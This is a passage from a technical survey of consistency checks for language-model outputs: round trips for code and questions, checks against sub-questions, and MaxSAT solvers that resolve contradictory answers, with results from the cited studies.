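Here x is the original code, x̂ is a rebuilt version, N_f is the number of descriptions and N_b is the number of versions rebuilt from each description. The sum covers all the rebuilt versions, and sim is 1 if a version passes every test and 0 otherwise. Allamanis and colleagues used three descriptions and rebuilt one version from each.

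In one case, Gemini Pro made three round trips from a function that skips recently seen items. One description left out an important condition and another was wrong. The third said to "discard the oldest element", although the original code only looks at that element. Code rebuilt from the third description removed the element and still passed, because the list drops its oldest element automatically a few lines later. The score was therefore 1/3, and the one pass does not show that its description was accurate.

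A model may also be able to rebuild the code without a description because the surrounding lines make its purpose obvious. To account for this, Allamanis and colleagues replace the description with "TODO: Implement." and measure how much the score drops. They call this drop the *forward lift*. The table shows three of the seven models they tested on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved on the first try | Round-trip correctness | Forward lift |
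|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5% | 8.3% | −0.2 points |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 63.4% | 34.8% | 19.6 points |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 75.6% | 40.2% | 30.4 points |

PaLM 2-S did no better with its own descriptions than without them. Across all seven models, round-trip correctness correlated at 0.96 with the share of tasks solved on the first try, and also at 0.96 on a set of data-science tasks. Each data point is a model, as in the translation competition. Round trips can therefore rank models on code for which nobody has written task descriptions.

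These results do not show that a round trip can find a bug. The original code in the HumanEval test was the benchmark's own solution, which is correct, but DeepSeek-Coder's round trips still failed about 60% of the time. Every failure would have been a false alarm if somebody had used it to flag the original program. A programmer who has a test suite also doesn't need a round trip to judge one program, because they can run the tests on it directly.

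A bug can also survive a round trip. Suppose someone asks for the average of the positive numbers in a list, and the model writes a program that adds the positive numbers but divides by the length of the whole list. For the list 4, 8, −3, the program returns 4 instead of 6. The bug may survive whether the round trip starts from the program or from the request.

| | Starting from the program | Starting from the request |
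|---|---|---|
| Original | The program with the bug | "Return the average of the positive numbers" |
| After the forward step | "Add the positive numbers and divide by the length of the list" | The program with the bug |
| After the backward step | A new program with the same bug | "Averages the positive numbers" |
| Comparison | Same output on every list | Same meaning |
| Result | Pass | Pass |

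If the round trip starts from the program, an accurate description includes the bug, and the comparison doesn't involve the request. If it starts from the request, the comparison can expose the bug, but only if the model describes what the program actually does. If the model carelessly describes the program's evident purpose instead, it corrects the error on the way back, as the trained translator did with "must". Allamanis and colleagues note that a model could also pass by reciting the code in the forward step instead of describing it, then copying it in the backward step. They consider this unlikely unless developers train a model to maximize the round-trip score.

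### When independently written programs disagree

One way to test a program without describing it is to have the model write several programs for the same request and run them on the same inputs. Another attempt at the averaging task might divide by the number of positive numbers, so that for the list 4, 8, −3 it would return 6 and the other program would return 4. This is repeated sampling, except that it compares the programs' outputs instead of their text.

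Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define a model's *incoherence* on a task as the probability that two of its programs give different outputs for the same input. Its *error* is the probability that one of its programs gives a wrong output. The lower limit that contradictions set on the error rate of answers holds for programs too, so

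incoherence ≤ 2 × error.

In practice the limit is loose. Across 16 models, incoherence on MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, averaged 12%. That guarantees an average error of at least 6%, but the actual average was 30%. On HumanEval the guaranteed minimum was 2.8% and the actual error was 10.5%.

A more useful signal is whether the programs disagree on any input. Valentin and colleagues had each model write ten programs per task and compared their outputs on 1,000 inputs. They counted a task as faulty if testing against a correct program revealed any error. The programs disagreed at least once on 69% of the faulty tasks in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. When they never disagreed, the average rate of wrong outputs fell from 30% to 19% on MBPP and from 11% to 5% on HumanEval, so agreement is reassuring on HumanEval but less so on MBPP.

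Valentin and colleagues say that their method never produces false positives. If every program for a task is correct, the programs cannot disagree, so the method never flags the task. But the guarantee covers the task rather than any particular program. If nine out of ten programs are right and one is wrong, the method flags the task, even though a program picked at random from the ten has a 90% chance of being correct. The guarantee also assumes that each input has exactly one correct output. For example, if a task asks for an average without mentioning empty lists, two correct programs can behave differently.

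Detection improves with more programs. For GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs revealed 40% of faulty tasks, ten revealed 72% and fifty revealed 81%, though fifty take about five times as much computation as ten. Detection also rose with the randomness of the model's output, from 54% at a low setting to 81% at a high one. Part of that gain may come from stray mistakes that the model would not make at the low setting.

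### Code, description and specification

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) tests a program against a plain-English description of what it should do and a *formal specification*, which states in logic what must be true before and after the program runs. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the specification requires that the list isn't empty and that the result is an element of the list and at least as large as every other element.

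Clover checks all three pairs in both directions. GPT-4 does the rebuilding, and a verifier built into the programming language Dafny does the proofs.

| Starting from | Rebuilt or checked | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Specification | Dafny proves that the code satisfies the specification |
| Specification | Code | Old and new code give the same outputs on five inputs |
| Description | Specification | Dafny proves that the old and new specifications are equivalent |
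| Specification | Description | GPT-4 judges whether the two descriptions match |
| Description | Code | Old and new code give the same outputs on five inputs |
| Code | Description | GPT-4 judges whether the two descriptions match |

A program must pass all six checks. The first is a proof rather than a round trip, and it is not enough alone. If a specification for finding the largest number in a list doesn't require the result to be in the list, a program could satisfy it by returning a number larger than every element.

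Sun and colleagues wrote 60 textbook-level programs with correct descriptions and specifications, and four faulty versions of each. They made the faulty versions by altering the description, the specification, both, or the code together with the specification. Dafny's proof alone would have accepted all 240, but Clover rejected every one. Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs when it tried each check once (a 25% false-alarm rate), and 52 when it tried each check up to ten times and counted any success as a pass (13%). Most of the false alarms came from GPT-4 writing invalid Dafny.

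The individual checks were weaker when they allowed ten attempts instead of one. When both the description and the specification were too weak, the check that rebuilds a description from the specification rejected 24 of 60 faulty versions after one attempt and 4 after ten. With ten attempts, no single check caught more than 43 of these 60 versions, but the six together caught them all because they use different methods and so miss different errors.

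Planted errors may be easier to catch than the ones models make, so two other results are stronger evidence. In one, GPT-4 wrote the code and the specification from the description, with 20 tries for each of the 60 programs. At least one try was correct for 41 programs, and Clover accepted a correct try for 39 of them without accepting any incorrect one. In the other, Sun and colleagues ran Clover on an outside collection of 50 Dafny programs that people had translated from Python. Of the 33 programs it could handle, it accepted 24, all of them correct, and rejected 9, of which 6 were wrong. So 67% of the rejected programs were wrong, compared with 18% of all 33. Clover caught all six errors, but that is a small sample, and a method that misses a quarter of errors could plausibly do the same.

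Sun and colleagues did not test programs in which the code, the specification and the description are all wrong in the same way. They note that the three parts would then form a correct program for a different task. If the user writes the description, this can happen only if the user described the wrong thing. But if a model misreads a request and writes all three parts from that misreading, all six checks can pass.

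### Writing a question for a known answer

In another kind of round trip, the model receives an answer, writes a question that has that answer, and then answers its own question in a new request. Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024) did this with 16 models and 3,443 answers from arithmetic and trivia in *Reverse Question Answering*.

To write a question with the answer 488, GPT-4 produced "What is the sum of the first eight prime numbers?" It then answered 77, which is correct, so the error was in the question. Claude Opus made the same kind of mistake with "127 countries". It asked how many UN members have no veto in the Security Council and then correctly answered 188.

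A failed round trip here leaves a question and an answer that a grader can check separately, unlike a sentence that comes back garbled. Together, the two grades show which step was at fault. Balepur and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o as the grader, and it agreed with human judges about 90% of the time on whether a question fitted its answer.

| Question fits the given answer | Model answers its own question correctly | Answers match | Step at fault |
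|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| No | Yes | No | Writing the question |
| Yes | No | No | Answering |
| No | No | No | Both |

These four combinations covered 91% of cases, and Balepur and colleagues attributed the rest to grading errors and flawed questions, such as ambiguous ones. In principle, an error can go undetected in this round trip too. GPT-4 could have answered its question about prime numbers with 488, and the answers would have matched even though both steps were wrong. That is unlikely to happen by chance, because there are hundreds of possible numbers.

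Which step failed depended on the type of answer. When the answer was a number, most models often failed the check, but rarely because of the answering step alone. Claude Opus answered its own faulty question correctly in 33% of cases. When the answer was an obscure fact, the answering step was usually the one that failed. A mismatch on a number is therefore weak evidence that the model's answer to the question is wrong, but it is a good reason to reject the question, which is useful to a teacher who has a model write exam questions.

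Many of the faulty number questions involved several steps, such as adding up primes or counting the legs of a human, a cat and a spider. The valid ones were more often simple, such as "What is 19²?" A model that fails the check has often tried to write a harder question than it needed to. Llama 3 and Command R were more than 80 percentage points less accurate at writing questions for three-digit numbers than at answering arithmetic questions. When the answers were words, the models wrote questions slightly more accurately than they answered them in 31 of 32 comparisons.

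A user checking a model's answer to their own question needs a different reverse task, because the model could write a good question for a wrong answer. Balepur and colleagues mention earlier tests that blank out part of the question and have the model fill it in from the answer. If a model says that 118 + 211 is 319, for example, the reverse task is to find the number that gives 319 when added to 118. The correct reply is 201, which contradicts the 211 in the original question and reveals the error. This works because only one number fits the blank, and a model that makes a mistake in the addition won't necessarily make the matching mistake in the subtraction.

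## Checking the steps: sub-questions of a multi-step answer

Many answers depend on several facts, and a person who doubts such an answer can ask the model for each fact separately. For example, the answer to "Where was the director of *Alien* born?" depends on who directed the film and where that person was born. If a model gets both of these right but names a different town when asked the whole question, its answers are inconsistent, and its answer to the whole question is wrong. But a model can also get a step wrong and the whole question right, and then the check counts against a correct answer.

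### Two steps, four patterns

The procedure in *Operadic consistency* (2026) takes three requests, all with randomness turned off. Applied to the film, they are:

1. Ask the whole question, "Where was the director of *Alien* born?" The reply is the *direct answer*.
2. Ask the first step, "Who directed *Alien*?"
3. Put the model's own reply into the second step, for example "Where was Ridley Scott born?" The reply is the *step-by-step answer*.

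The direct answer passes if it agrees with the step-by-step answer. The second question uses the model's own answer to the first, so the check needs no answer key, but any mistake about the director carries over into the question about the birthplace.

The correct replies are Ridley Scott and South Shields, a town in England. A likely mistake is James Cameron, who directed the sequel, *Aliens*, and was born in Kapuskasing, Canada. Somebody with an answer key could sort the results into four patterns:

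| Steps | Direct answer | Example | Check | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Right | Scott, South Shields; direct answer South Shields | Pass | The model knows the facts and can combine them |
| Both right | Wrong | Scott, South Shields; direct answer London | Fail | The model knows the facts but did not combine them |
| At least one wrong | Right | Cameron, Kapuskasing; direct answer South Shields | Usually a fail | The model took a shortcut, or the steps do not suit the question |
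| At least one wrong | Wrong | Cameron, Kapuskasing; direct answer Kapuskasing or London | Pass if the errors match, otherwise a fail | The model lacks a fact or has a false belief |

Without an answer key, a person can see that a direct answer failed the check, but not whether the failure is a false alarm, where the direct answer is right and a step is wrong. False alarms become more common as questions require more steps. Suppose a model gets the direct answer right 80% of the time and each step right 90% of the time. Suppose also that its errors are independent, one wrong step makes the step-by-step answer wrong, and two wrong answers never match. With two steps, the step-by-step answer is right 81% of the time, and a direct answer that fails the check has a 43% chance of being right. With five steps, the step-by-step answer is right 59% of the time, and a direct answer that fails has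 a 62% chance of being right, so most failures would be false alarms.

### Right steps, wrong answer

When both steps are right, the correct answer to the whole question follows from them, so a different direct answer must be wrong. In 2022, Press and colleagues found that GPT-3 models often made this error on two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and they called it the *compositionality gap*. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the share of questions on which a model gets both steps right but the whole question wrong, and reports that newer models have it too.

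A model that answers immediately has to identify the director and use him to find the birthplace without writing his name down. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes research finding that a network's later layers often don't use the name that links the two steps, even when the model has retrieved it correctly.

One correct reply to a sub-question may not show that a model knows the fact, however, since it might get the same fact wrong in another wording. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, therefore counted a failure to combine facts only if the model had answered every sub-question correctly and every rewording of each fact consistently. They used 390 questions about dates and the order of events, such as whether the telephone or flight came first. Requiring consistency across rewordings removed 15% to 44% of the cases that would have passed a check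 of the sub-questions alone.

Failures remained, and their rate varied widely among models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Three models did about equally well on the individual facts, with 88% to 90% of them stable. On questions that combined two facts, Qwen3-8B failed on none of 17 cases, Qwen2.5-7B on 12% of 25, and DeepHermes-3 on 47% of 19. With six facts, every model that had enough stable facts to be tested failed at least two thirds of the time. Letting the models write out their reasoning cut the failures to between a third and a fifth.

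Reasoning models, which write out steps before they answer, should therefore show less of this pattern than models that have to answer immediately. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests recent models without letting them write anything first. One example question is which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of such two-step questions right and 34% of three-step ones, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

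The step-by-step answer is not always a good replacement for the direct one. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer questions from two documents, one for each step. When the question and documents were all in English, the model answered both steps correctly in 14% of the cases where its final answer was wrong. When the researchers added the sub-questions to the prompt in such cases, the overlap between the model's words and the correct answer rose from 7% to 40%, so many answers were still wrong or incomplete.

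In *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, an early study of this problem, Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) tested models that OpenAI offered in 2022 and 2023. They defined *compositional consistency* as a model giving the same final answer when a step is replaced with the model's own answer to that step. For example, they asked a model for the 2 × 3 in (2 × 3) + (6 / 2). If it replied 6, they compared its answer to the original expression with its answer to 6 + (6 / 2). They counted a case as consistent only if the model also got the step right, which requires an answer key, but the matching final answers could still be wrong.

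On 400 arithmetic expressions, even GPT-4 was consistent less than half the time. On a second task, translating questions about US geography into a database language, every model was consistent less than 65% of the time. In 90% of the inconsistent arithmetic cases, the model got the step right but gave two different final answers. More accurate models were also more consistent, but this is a comparison between models, not between individual answers.

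The same study introduced *hypothetical consistency*, a model's ability to predict what it would say in another context. The researchers showed a model the beginning of a text and asked it to pick its own continuation from five options, which also included the real continuation and those of three other models. The smaller GPT-3 models did no better than the 20% expected from guessing, and the largest picked its own words 26% to 37% of the time, depending on the text and the number of words. GPT-4 reached about 60% on everyday dialogues. Failing this test shows little about whether an answer is true, because a continuation of a dialogue has no correct version.

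### Right answer, wrong step

A model can answer a multi-step question correctly without getting the steps right if it uses a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" because her name and that country often appear in the same texts, or because it is a common answer to questions about countries.

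Before large language models took over, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, examined three systems that answered questions from a set of Wikipedia paragraphs. They graded the final answer and both steps for 1,000 questions. Their counts, which accept near matches as correct, show how often the final answer was right for each combination of steps:

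| Steps | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90% | 92% | 90% |
| Only the first wrong | 84% | 90% | 75% |
| Only the second wrong | 50% | 43% | 29% |
| Both wrong | 41% | 39% | 30% |

A mistake in the first step did little harm. One question asked in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a movie in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York police detective. A system correctly answered 1999, but when asked to name the movie, it answered *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. It may have found the year next to the band's name. The system got the second step right because Tang and colleagues put the correct movie into that question. In a check without an answer key, the second step would have asked about *True Lies*, and the correct answer, 1999, would probably have failed the check.

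Newer models can also answer a multi-step question correctly but get its steps wrong. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which correctly gave August 5, 1948 as the birth date of the artist who painted the cover of *The Savage Frontier*. When the question was split into steps, the model named the artist as Keith Parkinson instead of Larry Elmore and gave Parkinson's birth date.

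But a wrong step doesn't always mean that the model guessed. Meng and colleagues removed every question that their models could answer without both documents. Gemma still got the first step wrong in 7% of the cases where its final answer was right and everything was in English. The share reached 33% for Chinese questions in which at least one document was in another language. The researchers then deleted words from the documents and measured the effect on the answer. In these cases, the document for the first step still supplied at least a third of the influence, so the model seems to have used information that it could not state when asked. However, adding unrelated documents on similar topics sharply reduced accuracy on these questions.

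Multiple-choice and true/false questions make lucky answers more common. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) examined outputs with a wrong choice, wrong reasoning or both. On one set of true/false questions, about 96% of these outputs from the model Gemma had the right choice but wrong reasoning. If a check of the steps flagged them, the flags would be useful to a teacher who wants sound reasoning, but they would be false alarms for someone who only wants to know whether the choice is right.

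### How well agreement predicts a right answer

*Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency* (Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to predict right answers from related knowledge, using background questions instead of steps. For each multiple-choice question about common sense, the researchers found facts in a database that connected its concepts. They turned the facts into yes/no questions, such as whether people use books for school, and added false versions because some small models answered yes to almost everything. They then predicted that a model would get the main question right if it did well on the background questions.

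Background knowledge was only somewhat predictive. The average precision of the predictions rose with model size up to 30 billion parameters, then leveled off at 66 billion. Part of the rise may come from the measure itself, because even if the background questions were useless, average precision would be about equal to the model's accuracy and so would be higher for more accurate models. The method also needs the correct answers to the background questions. It is not a consistency check, because these questions share only a topic with the main one, and the model can get them wrong without contradicting its main answer.

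Yang, Yan and Agrawal (2024), in *Decompose and Compare Consistency*, compared direct and step-by-step answers from models that answer questions about images. A model answered about four to six sub-questions per image. Then either the same model or a separate language model, which couldn't see the image, used the replies to work out an answer to the original question. The direct answer passed if it matched that answer. The table shows the percentage of direct answers that each method misjudged, by passing a wrong answer or failing a right one, averaged over six tasks.

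| Model | Pass every answer | Rewordings | Steps, combined by the same model | Steps, combined by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA1.5-7B | 50.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 32.4 |
| Idefics2-8B | 40.2 | 36.4 | 30.8 | 34.8 |
| InternVL1.5-25.5B | 32.1 | 32.0 | 26.8 | 33.8 |

For InternVL, the most accurate model, checking with rewordings was no better than trusting every answer, while checking the steps was somewhat better. For LLaVA, the least accurate, checking the steps worked better than checking with rewordings only when a separate language model combined the steps. The comparison slightly favored rewordings, because the researchers chose how many disagreements counted as a failure after seeing which number worked best.

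The most direct recent evidence comes from Madhwal and colleagues, who tested nine language models on 1,433 multi-step questions from six datasets. In one version of the check, the model answered each sub-question in a separate request, with its earlier answers filled in, and then used these sub-questions and answers to give a final answer. The model's direct answer to the full question passed if another model judged that it agreed with this final answer. The table shows results on four of the datasets for GPT-5.1, which reasons before it answers. The accuracies of answers that passed and failed were calculated from the precision, recall and pass rates in the study.

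| Question set | Direct answers right | Pass rate | Right after a pass | Right after a fail | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 85% | 89% | 91% | 31% | 47% |
| Mintaka | 86% | 92% | 91% | 36% | 39% |
| FRAMES | 72% | 70% | 88% | 38% | 70% |
| MuSiQue | 54% | 60% | 69% | 32% | 60% |

On all four sets, a direct answer that failed the check was more likely wrong than right, although about a third of the answers that failed were correct. Passing the check was most informative on FRAMES, where it raised the chance that the answer was right from 72% to 88%. Across all six sets, the check's AUROC for GPT-5.1 was between 0.65 and 0.77. Asking the model whether it was sure of its answer gave an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.74 and did worse than the check on five of the six sets.

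Repeated sampling was a stronger baseline. The researchers drew seven answers per question and used the size of the largest group that agreed as the score. On three of the sets, they compared this with a version of the check that puts all the sub-questions into one prompt. For Llama 3.3 70B, the check had an average AUROC of 0.81, against 0.65 for repeated sampling. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated sampling was slightly ahead, at 0.76 against 0.73. Compared with a plain answer, the check used 5.6 times as many tokens and repeated sampling used 6.5 times as many.

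When the model is strong, a disagreement seldom reveals the right answer. In Madhwal and colleagues' breakdown of GPT-5.1's inconsistent cases, both answers were wrong in 67%, only the direct answer was right in 18%, and only the step-by-step answer was right in 15%. The 18% is lower than the false-alarm rates in the table, so the breakdown probably counts disagreements differently. By either count, switching to the step-by-step answer after a failed check would not improve accuracy. Asking the steps separately lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy on five of the six sets, by 3 to 8 percentage points.

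Weaker models gained much more from answering step by step. On Bamboogle, Qwen2.5-72B was right 32% of the time when it answered directly and 61% when it answered step by step. Some methods build a tree of supporting claims to decide which answer to keep.

Since reasoning models write out their steps, another option is to look for mistakes in those steps. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when the first step was wrong, the accuracy of the final answer dropped by 40% on average, and by 33% on easier questions. This supports the idea that a mistaken step is a warning sign. But the researchers needed an answer key to tell which first steps were wrong, so the result doesn't show how well a model's answer to a separate sub-question would reveal a mistake.

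In long science and engineering problems, getting the steps right is often the hard part. *Classroom Final Exam* (2026) gave models a problem's sub-questions either with or without the correct answers, and including the answers consistently helped more. On problems like these, a model that gets a step wrong when asked separately may well have made a similar mistake in its direct answer. If both mistakes lead to the same result, the check passes even though the answer is wrong.

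### Who writes the sub-questions

This check requires splitting the question into steps, and a bad split can make a correct answer fail. Suppose the question asks where the director of the first *Alien* film was born, and the split drops the word "first". A model could then reasonably name James Cameron, who directed the sequel, and the check would compare his birthplace with Ridley Scott's.

Madhwal and colleagues avoided this problem by using existing step-by-step annotations where a question set had them, having Gemini 2.5 Flash write the rest, and checking every split by hand. An ordinary user would have to rely on a model to split the question. When the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B split 120 of their questions, they judged 103 of the splits (86%) valid.

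A 14% error rate in the splits matters a lot when the direct answers are usually right. On Mintaka, GPT-5.1 failed the check on only about 8% of questions, and 64% of those direct answers were wrong. If one split in seven were invalid and half of the invalid ones led to a different answer, the failure rate would rise to about 14%, and only about 38% of the answers that failed would be wrong. A stronger model would presumably write better splits than Qwen2.5-72B did.

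The typical faults in a set of sub-questions are missing steps and irrelevant ones. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of methods that give models more computation per question, warns about both. *Confidence-guided Refinement Reasoning for Zero-shot Question Answering* (2025) gives an example in which two of the generated sub-questions were only loosely related to the main question.

Missing steps appear to do more harm. *From Query to Logic* (2025) compared the number of sub-questions its system wrote with the number of facts each question required. Its F1 score measures how closely the final answers matched the correct ones.

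| Sub-questions written | Share of questions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| One too few | 12.4% | 0.408 |
| The right number | 46.4% | 0.479 |
| One too many | 39.2% | 0.686 |

The system did best with one more step than it needed. Part of the difference may come from the questions, since a system is more likely to leave out a step when the question is hard to parse. The number of steps is also a crude measure, because a split can have the right number of steps but the wrong sub-questions.

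## Deciding which of several contradictory answers is wrong

When a model's answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* tested seven models on 3,200 sets of logic problems, asking about each statement in a separate request. Models often accepted the premises but denied the conclusion that follows from them, with failure rates from 17% to 58%. If there are two premises, the mistake could be in either premise or in the conclusion.

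Sometimes the type of question is enough to decide which answer is wrong. In Gu and Chen's tests, GPT-5.4-mini got nearly all of the original questions right but only 72.4% of the contrapositives, so if the two answers conflict, the one to the contrapositive is almost certainly wrong. But few users have graded results for each type of question, and many contradictions involve more than two answers. The usual method is to weight each answer, normally by the model's confidence in it, and remove the contradiction by rejecting answers with as little total weight as possible.

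### The cheapest consistent set

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, built an early system that works this way. Two of their examples are the answer "a poodle is a dog", with a weight of 0.9, and the rule "if something is a dog, it has a tail", with a weight of 0.8. Suppose the model also answers, with a confidence of 0.6, that a poodle has no tail. These three statements can't all be true. There are four ways to settle the two questions about poodles, and each has a cost:

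| Is a poodle a dog? | Does it have a tail? | What has to go | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "A poodle has no tail" | 0.6 |
| Yes | No | "Dogs have tails" | 0.8 |
| No | No | "A poodle is a dog" | 0.9 |
| No | Yes | Both answers | 1.5 |

The cheapest option is to reject "a poodle has no tail", which is correct.

Computer scientists call this problem *weighted MaxSAT* (maximum satisfiability). Each statement has a weight, and the task is to mark each basic claim true or false so that the total weight of the violated statements is as small as possible. As *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) explains, some versions also include hard statements, which no solution may violate. Forty yes/no claims have about a trillion combinations, so people use specialized programs called solvers instead of listing every combination in a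 table.

The quality of the result depends on the weights. If the model's confidence that a poodle is a dog were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the third row would have the lowest penalty, 0.5. The solver would then conclude that a poodle is not a dog and has no tail. These answers are consistent, but the solver would have changed a right answer to a wrong one and kept the original mistake.

Adding up confidences can also go wrong when many weak answers contradict a strong one. Suppose an answer with a 0.99 probability of being right contradicts two answers that each have a probability of 0.6. The solver rejects the strong answer because the weak answers' confidences add up to 1.2, which is more than 0.99. But if the answers' errors are independent apart from the contradiction, the strong answer has a 0.98 probability of being right. The solver finds the most probable consistent set if it weights each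 answer by the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The strong answer then has a weight of 4.6, and the two weak ones have a combined weight of 0.8.

### What BeliefBank gained

Kassner and colleagues asked the question-answering model Macaw thousands of yes/no questions about 85 animals and plants. They supplied 2,612 rules. Some were implications, such as that a dog has a tail, and others were exclusions, such as that nothing is both a dog and a bird. They also added weak rules that run backward, such as that something with a tail is a dog, a cat or some other animal with a tail. Without these backward rules, the solver could remove most contradictions by deciding that everything is false.

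The solver raised the F1 score of Macaw's answers from 69.3 to 85.8, and the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied from 72.5% to 96.0%.

Macaw's errors were well suited to this kind of repair. It recognized about 98% of the true statements, but it also accepted many false ones, such as "a poodle is a bathroom", so only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. Such mistakes tend to contradict many correct answers. For example, Macaw said that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate, which an exclusion rule forbids. Rejecting "a pine is a plant" would have broken other rules, because Macaw also said that a pine is a tree, so the solver correctly rejected "a pine is a vertebrate".

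The same mechanism also produced new errors. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this answer because rats catch mice and have tails. Each of these facts was only weak evidence that a rat is a cat, but together they outweighed a strong rule supporting the correct answer.

Part of the accuracy gain may come from how the test was made. Kassner and colleagues labeled some facts about each animal or plant by hand and used their rules to work out the rest. The solver enforces the same rules, so an answer that obeys them is more likely to match the label, even where the rule has a real exception. They also needed 1,072 labeled facts about seven other animals and plants to set the weights of the rules, so the method still depends on some known answers.

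A second method, called feedback, put some of the model's earlier answers into the prompt for a new question. Macaw wrongly answered that swallows have gills, but it no longer did so when the prompt included the fact that swallows are not fish. Feedback raised F1 to 79.5 on its own and to 86.6 when combined with the solver. Feedback can also spread mistakes. When the prompt included the earlier wrong answer "a poodle is not a mammal", Macaw stopped answering that a poodle is a dog.

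### Finding the relations automatically

Writing thousands of rules by hand is impractical for most subjects. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, replaced the rules with a second model. Their method, ConCoRD, has four steps:

1. The main model gives one or more candidate answers to each question, with a probability for each.
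2. A small model turns each question and candidate answer into a statement.
3. A *natural language inference* model, which judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, compares the statements in pairs.
4. A MaxSAT solver picks the best combination of answers.

In one example, the model's most likely answer is Tbilisi for both the capital of Afghanistan and the capital of Georgia. The score for each combination of answers is the product of their probabilities. If two answers contradict each other, the score is also multiplied by 1 minus the second model's confidence in the contradiction. The table uses invented probabilities: 0.6 for Tbilisi and 0.4 for Kabul on the first question, 0.9 for Tbilisi and 0.1 for Atlanta on the second, and 0.9 for the contradiction.

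| Capital of Afghanistan | Capital of Georgia | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | 1.5 × 9 × 0.1 | 1.35 |
| Kabul | Tbilisi | 0.67 × 9 | 6.00 |
| Tbilisi | Atlanta | 1.5 × 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Kabul | Atlanta | 0.67 × 0.11 | 0.07 |

The model was less sure of the first answer, so the solver changes it to Kabul. The solver can choose the correct answer only if it is among the candidates.

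On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised the F1 score of Macaw's large version from 0.831 to 0.914. Macaw started from a higher score here than in Kassner and colleagues' experiment, so the two gains are not directly comparable. When hand-collected rules replaced the automatically detected relations, the score reached only 0.862. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that filtering out uncertain relations may be better than applying every rule rigidly.

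The gains were smaller on questions about images, where the solver chose between each model's two most likely answers. Accuracy rose from 65.6% to 70.6% for one model and from 78.4% to 80.4% for another. Choosing the right answer whenever it was one of the two would have given 82.4% and 88.2%, so the solver achieved about 30% and 20% of the possible improvement.

ConCoRD can also unfairly penalize statements that imply many others. If a true statement has 20 consequences and the model wrongly denies three of them, those three count against the statement, but the 17 the model accepts don't count in its favor. Mitchell and colleagues therefore gave a higher score to combinations in which a statement and its consequence are both true, which consistently improved the results.

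### Maieutic prompting

Someone with only one answer needs related statements to compare it with. In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write those statements.

The input is a statement that may be true or false, such as "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars". The model has to explain why it is true and why it is false. One of its explanations for "false" is that Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek. The method then asks the model whether each explanation is true and whether its negation is true, and keeps the explanation if the two answers are opposites. Otherwise, the model has to explain why that explanation is true and why it is false, which adds another level of explanations. The method discards branches that still end in an explanation that fails the negation test.

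The weight of each remaining explanation E at the end of a branch depends on how differently the model treats it and its negation:

weight = (p(E) − p(not E)) / (p(E) + p(not E)),

where p is the probability the model assigns to "true". If it gives an explanation 0.9 and its negation 0.3, for example, the weight is 0.5. A natural language inference model finds the relations among the explanations and the original statement, and a MaxSAT solver then decides which are true.

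Jung and colleagues compared the method with simpler prompts on three sets of true/false questions that require common sense or factual knowledge. The table shows accuracy in percent. Majority voting takes the most common answer from 20 that GPT-3 wrote with explanations.

| Question set | Plain question | Majority voting | Maieutic prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Com2Sense | 58.1 | 61.4 | 72.5 |
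| CSQA 2.0 | 54.1 | 60.8 | 69.5 |
| CREAK | 60.3 | 70.5 | 85.2 |

Accuracy on Com2Sense depended on the second level of explanations and on how the relations were estimated. With only one level, accuracy was 61.3%, the same as for majority voting. When Jung and colleagues estimated the relations from GPT-3's own probabilities instead of with the separate inference model, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 65.6%.

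These are large gains, but GPT-3 was barely better than guessing on plain questions, which left a lot of room for improvement. The method also did poorly at a different task, finding false statements in scientific text. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later reported that, with GPT-3.5, the method had an F1 score of 0.272 on this task, against 0.421 for using the model's own confidence.

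### Treating confidence as noisy evidence

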